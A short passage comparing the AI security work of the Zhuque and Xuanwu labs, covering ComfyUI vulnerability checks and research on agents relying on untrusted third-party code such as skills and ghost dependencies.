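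Zhuque and Xuanwu overlap the most in their work on AI security. Zhuque's A.I.G checks ComfyUI for known vulnerabilities, and Xuanwu found a new one in a ComfyUI add-on. Zhuque's studies of skills and Xuanwu's work on ghost dependencies both deal with the danger of agents relying on code from strangers. It is unclear whether the two labs coordinate any of this work.
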